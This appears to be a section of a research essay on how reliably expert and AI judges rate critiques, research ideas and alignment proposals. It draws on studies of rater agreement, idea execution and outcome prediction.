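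One position text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. According to one critique, the first premise already contains a moral claim. This is wrong, because the premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave this critique overall scores between 0 and 0.05, while Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave it 0.9. Another critique correctly identifies the second premise as the moral one, and the same experts gave it between 0.95 and 1.

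To measure agreement, four to six experts independently rated a set of about 50 critiques. They then spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences, with instructions not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the separate ratings, an expert's ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13 before discussion and by 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. The average includes each expert's own ratings, which makes the agreement look slightly closer than it is.

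Rechecking produced much of the same improvement without discussion. Emery Cooper's first ratings differed from the final average by 0.12, and rechecking them reduced the difference to 0.08. An organiser with little time for meetings could ask judges to recheck their rankings a few days later.

Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the text, and only three remained large after discussion. Cooper and colleagues also report that experts who disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was true agreed closely on how strong the critique was. This is encouraging for the builder/breaker tournament, where judges could rate each attack instead of deciding whether the whole proposal would work.

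The experts had advantages that judges in an open contest would lack. They had written the rating rules together. They also belong to the same research community, so they may share its mistakes. The critiques varied widely in quality too, and many of the AI-written ones were plainly weak.

A larger version of the dataset now makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which measures how well AI models reason about questions that experiments can't settle. This version contains 1,461 critiques of 560 position texts, with 2,140 expert ratings (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*). Another 20% of the index consists of decision theory questions with known answers. The remaining 20% tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether it ever assigns a higher probability to two claims both being true than to one of them being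 true. An organiser could use these consistency checks on AI judges of alignment proposals, because the checks don't require knowing which proposal is better.

Opus 5 had the highest score on the index in August 2026, at 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal model would score only about 91, because human ratings are noisy. For the argument ratings alone, the estimated limit is 85. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, this part of the score is 100 times the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings. A limit of 85 is therefore a correlation of 0.85, which implies that the experts' ratings have a repeatability of about 0.72, compared with 0.09 for first judgments in TASTE.

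Opus 5 leads on rating arguments but was close to chance at predicting which proposals the TASTE researchers preferred. Noise in the TASTE answers may be part of the reason. The tasks also differ, because rating a critique mostly requires following its logic, while choosing a research project requires guessing how experiments will turn out and how much the results will matter.

### Ideas that researchers carried out

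Testing whether judges recognise good research ideas requires carrying out the ideas, including some the judges disliked. Si, Hashimoto and Yang did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) with 43 ideas about language models, 19 written by human experts and 24 by an AI system. Reviewers had scored all the written proposals in an earlier study.

Si and colleagues assigned each idea at random to a researcher who had chosen its general topic. The researcher spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Four or five reviewers then scored each project without knowing whether the idea had come from a person or an AI system. The average scores, out of 10, were:

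| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

From the written ideas alone, reviewers expected the AI ideas to be 1.2 points more effective than the human ones. After seeing the results, they rated the AI ideas 0.7 points lower than the human ones. That final gap could be due to chance, but the change of 1.8 points is too large to be.

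The first reviewers therefore shared a bias in favour of the AI ideas, which matters for any alignment contest that accepts AI-written entries. The AI ideas in this study came from a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer systems may write ideas that hold up better.

Si and colleagues also found that, in most cases, an idea's scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative. Noise explains some of this. If the average scores at each stage had a repeatability of 0.5, the measured correlation would be only about 0.5 even if every idea's true quality were the same at both stages. With about 20 ideas in each group, the estimated correlation could also easily be off by 0.3.

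The second set of scores is still human opinion. Reviewers who had seen the experiments were better informed, but they could still have rewarded good writing or a fashionable topic.

### Predicting which idea works

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing methods from published papers, such as two ways of getting past an AI model's safety training. The correct answer was the method that had done better on most of the tests in the original paper, so it did not depend on anyone's opinion.

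Twenty-five experts judged 45 pairs, with five experts per pair. Most had published on the topic they judged, and they spent about nine minutes on each answer. The majority vote was right for 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%). Choosing the best expert on each topic in hindsight raised this only to 60%.

The experts matched the majority vote 75.1% of the time. Wen and colleagues compare this with agreement between NeurIPS committees, but each expert's own vote helps decide the majority, which raises the match rate. Five people voting by coin toss would each match their majority 69% of the time on average. The 75.1% figure corresponds to two experts agreeing about 59% of the time, which is similar to the rate for conference reviewers.

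These figures allow a direct test of the calculation for TASTE. If the experts' errors had been independent, an agreement rate of 59% would mean that each expert was right about 71% of the time and a majority of five about 85% of the time. The actual majority did no better than chance, so the experts must have agreed largely for reasons that had little to do with which method worked. Complexity may have swayed them, since they often favoured the more mathematical of two methods even when it had performed worse.

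Forty-five pairs are a small sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the gap between 85% and 49%. The choice of pairs may have contributed, because Wen and colleagues describe them as a challenging subset. Experts might do better on a random selection.

An AI system did better than the experts after learning from past results. Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search for related papers published before a cut-off date. The system was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. It was also right on 63.6% of pairs from unpublished projects, so it wasn't just recalling results it had read. Without the training, GPT-4.1 and other leading models of the time were close to chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models with similar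 training can match or beat leading models.

Training a model on results can correct a bias that every expert shares, but it requires thousands of ideas with known outcomes, and the model may be reliable only for similar ideas.

### How far these results carry over to alignment

Some alignment proposals closely resemble the ideas in these two studies. Six of the 43 ideas that researchers carried out were about safety, and alignment was one of the five topics in the prediction study. A proposal to make today's models harder to trick is tested in much the same way as other machine learning work, so experts are probably not much better at predicting its results.

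Other proposals depend on how a method will behave in systems more capable than any that exist, and neither study measured success of that kind. Experts may well do worse on these questions. Machine-learning researchers regularly find out which methods worked and can learn from their mistakes, but nobody has yet seen how today's alignment methods perform on those future systems. However, some alignment plans fail because their reasoning is flawed, and the argument ratings suggest that careful judges can often agree on such flaws without an experiment.

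The TASTE proposals would allow a more direct test. Under the rules, each was supposed to describe a project that two people could complete in about four months, so a funder could pay researchers to carry out a random sample, including some that scored badly. The results would show whether the original scores predicted which projects produced useful findings.
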